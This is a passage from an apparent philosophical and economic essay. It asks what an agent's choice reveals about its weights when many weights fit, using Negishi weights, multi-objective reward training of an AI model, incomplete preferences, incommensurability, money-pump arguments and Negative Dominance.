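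In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2016), a short post, the economist Brad DeLong objects that Stanton concedes too much when she writes that the weighted policies would be optimal only in a world where income can't be redistributed. He argues that they wouldn't be optimal even there. If welfare is the logarithm of wealth, the weights multiply each person's welfare by their wealth, and in his view a good government should count everyone's welfare equally whether or not it can redistribute.

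In the two-region example, suppose a policy to cut emissions costs each person in the rich region $100 and saves each person in the poor region $50 in damages, with no transfers of money. With Negishi weights, the policy isn't worth adopting, because $100 is more than $50. With equal weights, it is, because the rich lose about 0.002 units of welfare each and the poor gain about 0.01. A ban on transfers therefore doesn't justify Negishi weights. DeLong's correction strengthens Stanton's main criticism, at least for anyone who thinks people's welfare should count equally.

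A modeler who only wants to predict what markets will do can treat the weights as a calculating device. This as-if reading is no longer available to someone who uses the same weights to decide whether to adopt a policy, because they have to defend counting the rich region's welfare ten times as much. Likewise, someone who infers w = 0.6 from the choice of B and then uses it to choose the next policy has to defend that weight, whether or not it described anything about the first choice.

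Neither dispute depends on a kink. Harsanyi starts with a complete ranking of lotteries. If every combination of individual outcomes is possible, that ranking fixes the weights once the individual scales are set. In the two-region example, the front is smooth and the weights are exactly 10 to 1. Both disputes are about what a known weight means, while a kink adds uncertainty about its value. Solving one problem doesn't solve the other. Even if we grant the realist that the assistant has a weight and that it measures importance, the choice of B doesn't determine whether the weight is 0.3 or 0.6. And if training records showed that it was 0.6, Sen's question about what the scores measure would remain.

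Anyone who reuses the weights also has more freedom at a kink. If the Negishi modelers had started from an outcome at a kink, they could have recommended different climate policies by choosing different weights from the range, all of which reproduce the same starting point.

### Weights that a developer set

Training a model with explicit weights gives the realist a definite fact to cite. Training with w = 0.3 or w = 0.6 can lead to B, but if (80, 60) had been achievable, fully successful training would have led to it at w = 0.6 and still to B at w = 0.3. The weight is a causal fact about how each assistant came to be, and one can find it in the training records even if one can't recover it from the scores.

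The weight of 0.6 is still a fact about the training run, but the finished model may not contain anything that corresponds to it. Because real training can stop short of the optimum, 0.6 may not even support the behavior it caused.

Results from Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, illustrate how loosely the two can be connected. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. As baselines, they used fixed weights of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which favor accuracy, and (0.25, 0.375, 0.375), which favor the other two, with three different training algorithms. The figures are averages over the efficient versions of the model saved in each setup:

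| Algorithm | Weights that favor | Accuracy | Response length | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | accuracy | 0.832 | 701 | 0.962 |
| GRPO | efficiency | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |
| REINFORCE | accuracy | 0.789 | 837 | 0.977 |
| REINFORCE | efficiency | 0.778 | 676 | 0.985 |
| RLOO | accuracy | 0.827 | 677 | 0.965 |
| RLOO | efficiency | 0.830 | 565 | 0.967 |

Halving the weight on accuracy changed average accuracy by about one percentage point at most. With two of the three algorithms, the models trained to favor efficiency did better on all three measures, including accuracy. So on these averages, no set of positive weights would support the result of training for accuracy, not even the weights used in training. The differences in accuracy are small enough to be noise, so they aren't evidence that a lower weight on accuracy helps. But an observer who tried to infer from the scores which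 model had the higher weight on accuracy would often guess wrong.

Lu and colleagues used these fixed weights mainly to compare them with two methods that adjust the reward during training. The first keeps the weights that people set and multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger after a step that expands the set of score combinations that the saved models match or beat. Because it scales all three rewards equally, their relative weights don't change, and a developer can still say which weights the model was trained with.

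The second method changes the relative weights themselves, for cases where nobody has specified how much each objective should count. During training, the algorithm uses the gradients (the directions in which each reward would push the model's parameters) to estimate how much learning each objective contributes to overall improvement, and shifts weight toward those that contribute more. Lu and colleagues do this because some objectives are easier to learn than others and soon stop improving. A high weight on conciseness halfway through training therefore means that working on conciseness is productive at that point, not that conciseness matters more than accuracy.

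Such a run leaves a sequence of weights with no obvious way to reduce it to one, and an average can be badly misleading. Suppose a developer trains the assistant with w = 0.9 for the first half of a run and w = 0.1 for the second, and training reaches the optimum each time. The assistant learns C in the first half and A in the second. The average weight, 0.5, supports B, which the assistant had not adopted at the end of either half. The final weight does support the policy the assistant ends up with, but only because the second half was long enough to undo the first.

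### Whose weight it would be

Even a fixed training weight is first of all a fact about whoever set it. If a developer chose w = 0.6 after deliberating about how helpfulness compares with harm avoidance, they have taken a position, and users can ask for reasons or object when the next model departs from it. The same weight copied from someone else's code would have the same effect on the model, but it wouldn't reflect the developer's view of the principles.

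Sometimes a choice has supporting weights that nobody used to make it. Suppose a safety team requires harm avoidance of at least 80, and a product team then makes the assistant as helpful as it can. Together they choose B, like the third agent in the table. The safety team didn't consider how much its requirement would reduce helpfulness, and the product team had no option to trade harm avoidance for helpfulness. An outsider can calculate that weights from 0.2 to 2/3 support B, but neither team would recognize any of them as its own.

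The developer and the training algorithm selected B, but the finished assistant answers requests and may never have compared B with A or C. To learn whether it has weights of its own, an observer has to give it decisions, such as choosing between draft answers that differ in helpfulness and risk, and check whether one weight fits its choices. Its choices might consistently fit w = 0.3 although the developer trained it at 0.6. It might also accept a trade in one conversation and refuse the same trade in the next, in which case no single weight would describe its choices, even if the developer had trained it with one.

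## What a choice commits an agent to when many weights fit it

Even if a single weight fits all the agent's choices, the choice of B doesn't identify it. But many further decisions would be the same at every weight that supports B. A cautious proposal is to hold the agent to those decisions and leave all others open.

### What all the supporting weights agree on

B's supporting weights run from 0.2 to 2/3. Three possible trades show what that range settles:

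| Helpfulness | Harm avoidance | Worth accepting if w is at least | Verdict of the weights that support B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −2 | 1/6 | all accept |
| +10 | −30 | 3/4 | all reject |
| +20 | −20 | 1/2 | open |

Under all the weights, the agent accepts a trade that loses less than 0.25 points of harm avoidance per point of helpfulness gained and rejects one that loses more than 2. Between those rates, the answer depends on the weights, so the choice doesn't commit the agent either way. As in robust ordinal regression, checking the two ends of the range is enough. For the generalist policy with scores (6, 6, 6), the observer checks the three corners of the supporting set. At all three, the agent accepts a trade that gains 5 points on the first principle and loses 1 on each of the others. If the trade loses 2 on each of the others, the agent accepts it at some corners and rejects it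 at others.

These verdicts depend on the assumption that the agent has linear weights and applies them to other decisions. An agent that requires harm avoidance of at least 80 also chooses B, but it would refuse the first trade, because moving to (70, 78) would lower harm avoidance below 80. An agent that multiplies the two scores would accept the trade at B but refuse it at (90, 10), where the product would fall from 900 to 800. Without the assumption, the choice shows only that the agent took B when A, C and their mixtures were available.

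### Orderings that leave some pairs open

Economists have worked with incomplete rankings of this kind for decades. Sen's *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970) is about adding up the welfare of different people. Earlier writers had assumed that welfare was either fully comparable between people or not comparable at all, and Sen developed a continuum between the two. His approach lets the weights vary within a set and ranks one outcome above another only if it comes out ahead under every weighting in the set. We can then say that the Romans as a whole were worse off when Rome burned, even if Nero enjoyed himself, without knowing exactly how his pleasure compares with anyone else's loss.

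The size of the set of weights determines how many pairs of options get ranked. A single weight ranks every pair. If the set includes every w from 0 to 1, it ranks one option above another only when the first is at least as good on both principles and better on one, which is the Pareto ordering. B's range lies between these extremes.

In *Hard Choices* (1986), the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that while such a conflict is unresolved, an option is admissible if it is best by at least one of the rankings the agent hasn't ruled out. Under this rule, an observer can infer less from the choice of B. Suppose an agent has ruled out every weight except those from 0.1 to 0.3. On the original menu, A is best at the low end of that range and B at the high end, so both are admissible and the agent may pick B. But at w = 0.1, giving up 2 points of harm avoidance to gain 10 of helpfulness lowers the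 weighted sum by 0.8. The agent therefore isn't committed to that trade, even though it raises the sum at every weight that supports B. For an agent with a range of weights, the choice of B shows only that at least one of them lies between 0.2 and 2/3.

Robert Aumann and Truman Bewley applied the unanimity rule to uncertainty, where the weights are probabilities. Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, describes an agent under this rule as one that considers several probability distributions at once and ranks one option at least as high as another only if the first does at least as well under all of them.

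*Justifiable* preferences require only one distribution to support a ranking, whereas unanimity requires all of them to. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) compares the two approaches and notes that each satisfies at least one of two standard requirements, completeness (the agent can rank every pair) and transitivity. Unanimity can violate completeness. The single-distribution rule satisfies completeness but can violate transitivity. For example, among B's supporting weights, the change (+20, −20) is at least as good as no change at w = 0.6, and no change is at least as good as (+20, −19) at w = 0.3. Transitivity would then require (+20, −20) to be at least as good as (+20, −19), but it is worse at every weight in the range.

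A general theorem connects incomplete preferences to sets of weights. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) considers an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, except that they may be incomplete. It proves that some set of utility functions represents these preferences, meaning that the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility under every function in the set. The theorem requires a technical condition, which always holds when the number of prizes is finite.

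The representing set is not strictly unique. For example, the weights 0.2 and 2/3 produce the same ordering with or without the weights between them. So even a complete record of the agent's preferences couldn't show whether the agent "has" two weights or infinitely many. The theorem also requires the whole preference relation, which a single choice doesn't provide.

Dropping completeness is a smaller concession than it may seem. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes Aumann calling it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. He thought that it described people inaccurately, as the other axioms do, but that it was also hard to accept as a standard for how people should choose.

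### Three agents with open comparisons

An open comparison can be open for the observer, for the agent, or for both. For example, three agents might all choose B. The first has a weight of exactly 0.4 that nobody has observed, so every comparison is settled for the agent and can be open only for the observer. The second has vague weights, somewhere around 1/3 to 0.6. The third regards some pairs of options as on a par, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good.

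Philosophers discuss the last two cases under the heading of incommensurability. In *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz (2022) use the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who could join the Free French forces or stay with his elderly mother. Neither option seems better, they don't seem equally good, and more information wouldn't help. Joseph Raz holds that such options can't be compared at all. Ruth Chang holds that they are related in a fourth way, called parity, besides better, worse and equally good. John Broome holds that it is indeterminate which of the usual three relations applies.

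Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, compares a fixed option with a chain of others that improve gradually, such as an adventurous career with a secure one at every income. The secure career is better if its income is very high and worse if its income is very low, and somewhere in the middle there may be a zone without a determinate answer. For the assistant, the fixed option can be B and the chain can be (80, x), a policy with 80 points of helpfulness and x points of harm avoidance. At every weight from 1/3 to 0.6, B is better when x is below 50 and the other policy is better when x is above 70.

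Broome asks what is true between those limits. Suppose it is definitely false throughout the middle zone that either option is better. Take a policy near the upper limit, say (80, 70). It is false that B is better than this policy. If it were unclear whether the policy is better than B, the policy would have an advantage that B lacks. Broome's "collapsing principle" says that such an advantage is enough to make the policy better. So there can be no unclear cases at the limit, and the zone must have sharp edges.

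Broome supports the principle with a story about Canberra, which names its suburbs after great Australians. If it is false that Wye was greater than Exe, but not false that Exe was greater than Wye, the next suburb should obviously be named after Exe. But it is hard to believe that the zone has sharp edges in most comparisons, so he concludes that it is typically vague throughout.

Other philosophers have offered counterexamples to the collapsing principle. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out incommensurability and builds a formal model that allows both. Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, contrasts Broome's view with Raz's, on which all three of the usual relations definitely fail.

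Chang's case for parity has three steps, according to *Parity and Comparability*: some items don't stand in any of the three usual relations, they are still comparable, and vagueness doesn't explain this. The second step uses a chain like Broome's. B is clearly better than (80, 10), and so comparable with it. If raising one score by a single point never makes a comparable pair incomparable, then B is still comparable with (80, 60) after fifty such increases.

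*Parity and Comparability* objects that this premise may assume what Chang needs to prove. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chain argument depends on the vagueness of "is comparable with". If so, the argument fails in the same way as the ancient argument that removing one grain at a time can never turn a heap into something else.

B is still an easy choice for the second and third agents. It is the best of the original options at every weight from 1/3 to 0.6, so an agent with that whole range can choose it without hesitation. But on the smooth quarter disc, the same range makes every point on the rim from about (45, 89) to (83, 55) admissible. If the agent picked (60, 80), an observer would infer a weight of exactly 3/7, which is more precise than the agent's actual preferences.

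### The small-improvement test

The usual test for incomparability is to improve one option slightly and see whether the agent then prefers it. *There are no coherence theorems* gives two examples. If someone has no preference between two pots of ten dollars each, adding a dollar to one pot makes it the better choice. But if someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not make them prefer it.

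Suppose an agent prefers neither X nor Y, and X+ is slightly better than X. If X and Y were equally good, X+ would have to be better than Y. So if the agent still doesn't prefer X+ to Y, X and Y weren't equally good, and the agent has what the post calls a preferential gap.

This test is easy to misapply at a kink. It applies only when the agent has no preference to begin with, and choosing B over C doesn't establish that. Suppose the assistant chooses B over C = (80, 40), and still chooses B when the developers raise C's harm avoidance to 45. This doesn't show that the assistant is indifferent to the improvement. An agent with w = 0.4 would make the same choices, because it strictly prefers B and would switch only if C's harm avoidance rose above 66.7. The wider B's supporting set, the more C could improve while some agent with a precise weight still chose B.

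Even when the agent sincerely reports no preference, the argument doesn't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in "better than", "worse than" and "equally as good as", as *The small improvement argument* (2008) points out. Someone whose weights are vague may also be unable to say that the improved option is better.

### Choices that tell the agents apart

A better experiment offers the same exchange in both directions. The observer gives the agent B and offers to replace it with (80, x), then gives it (80, x) and offers to replace it with B. Suppose that an agent with a range of weights moves only when all of them favor the move:

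| Agent | Moves from B to (80, x) | Moves from (80, x) to B |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.4 | when x is above 66.7 | when x is below 66.7 |
| Every weight from 1/3 to 0.6 | when x is above 70 | when x is below 50 |
| w = 0.5, moves only for a gain of more than 5 | when x is above 70 | when x is below 50 |

The first agent has a single switching point. The second keeps whatever it has when x is between 50 and 70, and an improvement of one or two points in that range usually doesn't change its choice. The small-improvement test is meant to detect this pattern, and the observer has found it without relying on the agent's choice of B over C.

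The third agent has an exact weight but responds to these offers just as the second does, because it applies a fixed penalty to every move. The observer can tell them apart by doubling the size of the exchange. For a gain of 40 points of helpfulness, the second agent, which has a range of weights, will give up at most 20 points of harm avoidance. The third will give up nearly 30, because the fixed penalty matters less in a larger exchange.

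This check doesn't rule out a different explanation. An agent might use w = 1/3 whenever it starts with B and w = 0.6 whenever it starts with the other policy, as people often value a thing more once they own it. Its switching points would match the second agent's at every size. Mandler treats such a person as a collection of selves, each with complete preferences, and attributes a preference to the person only when all the selves share it. By this definition, the agent's preferences are incomplete too. Someone who considers the ownership effect a bias would describe the same choices differently.

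Forced choices hide the gap altogether. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the preference data used to align AI systems because it usually comes from people who had to pick one of two answers and couldn't call them incomparable. Suppose an agent has to choose between B and (80, 60), and each time draws a weight uniformly at random between 1/3 and 0.6. It picks (80, 60) 37.5% of the time. If (80, 65) replaces (80, 60), the agent picks it about 64% of the time. An observer who assumed a single exact weight would treat the less frequent choices as errors. The paper likewise argues that forcing a preference can make a fully rational person seem to have limited rationality.

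Vague weights are much harder to distinguish from parity. If Broome is right, an agent whose options are definitely neither better nor worse has sharp limits at 50 and 70, while an agent with vague weights doesn't. But every agent has to do something when x is 69, 70 or 71, and ordinary inconsistency could make a sharp limit look blurred. In Rabinowicz's model, vagueness and incommensurability can occur together, so even a limit that really is blurred wouldn't rule out parity.

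Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, goes further and argues that choices alone can't clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. This seems too strong for equality if the observer can repeat the offers with small improvements, since improving one of two equally good options makes it the better one. It is hard to see how further offers of this kind could distinguish vagueness from parity. The observer could let the agent answer "incommensurable", but as Wang notes, the answer is informative only if whoever gives it can tell incommensurability from indifference and uncertainty.

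The agent's builder can avoid the guesswork. Wang sketches a system with several reward models whose weights differ slightly, in which the agent counts as having a preference only if all the models rank the options the same way. For example, models with w = 1/3 and w = 0.6 would both select B from the original menu. They would rank B and (80, 60) differently, and the agent could report that comparison as hard. Wang offers this as a concept and doesn't test whether it is technically feasible.

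### Do open comparisons lead to waste?

An agent that leaves comparisons open may trade itself into a worse position. For example, the agent whose weights run from 1/3 to 0.6 has no preference between B and (80, 60), or between (80, 60) and (60, 79). If it starts with B, it might accept both swaps in turn and end up with a policy that matches B except for one point less harm avoidance. Chang proposed a sequence of this form in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discusses it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Gustafsson uses such sequences to argue that violating the axioms of expected utility is irrational, because the agent can end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even when it knew the whole decision problem in advance.

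*There are no coherence theorems* replies that nothing forces this agent to lose. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives an example of circular preferences, in which someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. They pay a penny to exchange mushrooms for pineapple, then exchange pineapple for onions and onions for mushrooms for free, and end up with mushrooms again. A strict preference leads them to make each exchange, whereas the agent that swapped B for (80, 60) could have declined either swap without acting against any preference.

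The post therefore proposes that an agent never choose an option that is strictly worse, by its own preferences, than one it turned down earlier. After giving up B, the agent would refuse (60, 79) because B scores higher under each of its weight vectors. The post argues that this policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

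The proof is by contradiction. An agent that looks ahead won't continue to a later stage if everything there is worse than something it can have now, so at least one later option must be acceptable. Suppose the policy conflicted with a preference. It would have to exclude a later option P because P is worse than some earlier option, and leave only an option Q that is worse than P. By transitivity, Q would also be worse than the earlier option, so no later option would be acceptable.

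Other rules for handling open comparisons don't do as well. An agent that swaps only when all its weights favor the swap avoids the sequence that ended at (60, 79). But if the second offer were (60, 81), the agent would refuse both swaps and stay with B, although accepting both would have given it one more point of harm avoidance. To get that point, it has to compare whole plans rather than one swap at a time.

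The policy needs refining when agents can mix options. Suppose the agent swaps B for (80, 60) and then swaps that for (70, 69). Neither option it gave up scores higher than (70, 69) under every one of its weight vectors, so the policy permits both swaps. Yet an even mix of those two options scores (70, 70), which is equal on the first objective and better on the second. The agent avoids this loss only if it also treats the mixtures it could have had as options it turned down.

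With that refinement, the agent's final option is no worse than any mixture it passed up, so by a standard result about convex sets, some weight in its range supports that option. Anyone who sees only the final option could therefore describe the agent as having had an exact weight all along. This partly supports critics of incomplete preferences, since an agent that avoids waste ends up looking like one with complete preferences. Defenders can reply that the same agent could just as well have stayed with B, which a different set of weights supports. Even an observer who knew everything about the agent's values before the first offer couldn't have predicted which weights would fit.

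### A later objection that needs only one decision

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, give an argument against incomparability that doesn't rely on a sequence of trades. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and a slightly better artist's life is still incomparable with the banker's. Consider two lotteries that each use a coin flip to assign lives to two people. In the first, the coin decides which of them becomes the artist and which the banker. In the second, both get the better artist's life on heads and the banker's life on tails.

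Each person has the same chances in both lotteries, except that the second offers a better version of the artist's life. So the second lottery seems better for both of them, and therefore better overall. But every result of the second lottery is incomparable with every result of the first. By a principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Negative Dominance, a lottery can't be better than another if none of its possible results is better than any of the other's. These two conclusions conflict, and the easiest way to avoid this is to deny that the lives are incomparable.

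*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves a related impossibility result for options with several dimensions. The same conflict arises for the assistant. Compare a policy that scores (70, 70) with a coin flip between (80, 61) and (60, 80). Over the range of weights from 1/3 to 0.6, neither result of the coin flip counts as better or worse than (70, 70), because each scores higher at some weights and lower at others. But the coin flip averages (70, 70.5), which scores higher at every weight in the range. An agent that applies its weights to average scores and picks the option that scores higher at all of them will accept the coin flip, even though neither of its results is better than (70, 70), and so rejects Negative Dominance.

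Tarsney and colleagues consider this the most natural reply for anyone who wants to keep incomparability, especially if they understand it as indeterminacy between several complete rankings. Each of those rankings favors the coin flip, so the preference for it is determinate. The reply is less attractive to "deferentialists", who think that an agent may decline a lottery if it knows that, however the coin lands, it won't prefer what it gets. They would have to give up that position to accept the reply.

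Tarsney and colleagues also mention a reason to distrust the objection. With infinitely many possible results and no upper limit on the number of people, Negative Dominance can conflict with the principle that what is better for everyone is better overall, even if all lives are comparable. At least one of the two principles must then have exceptions, and a defender of incomparability can suggest that the coin flip is another exception.

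The coin flip also gives an observer another way to study the three agents. The agent with w = 0.4 accepts it, and so does the agent with vague weights if its vagueness is indeterminacy between exact weights. An agent that regards the options as on a par might also accept it, or might see no reason to prefer it. An agent that understands the offer and still says it has no preference is probably not comparing weighted averages, whether with one weight or many.
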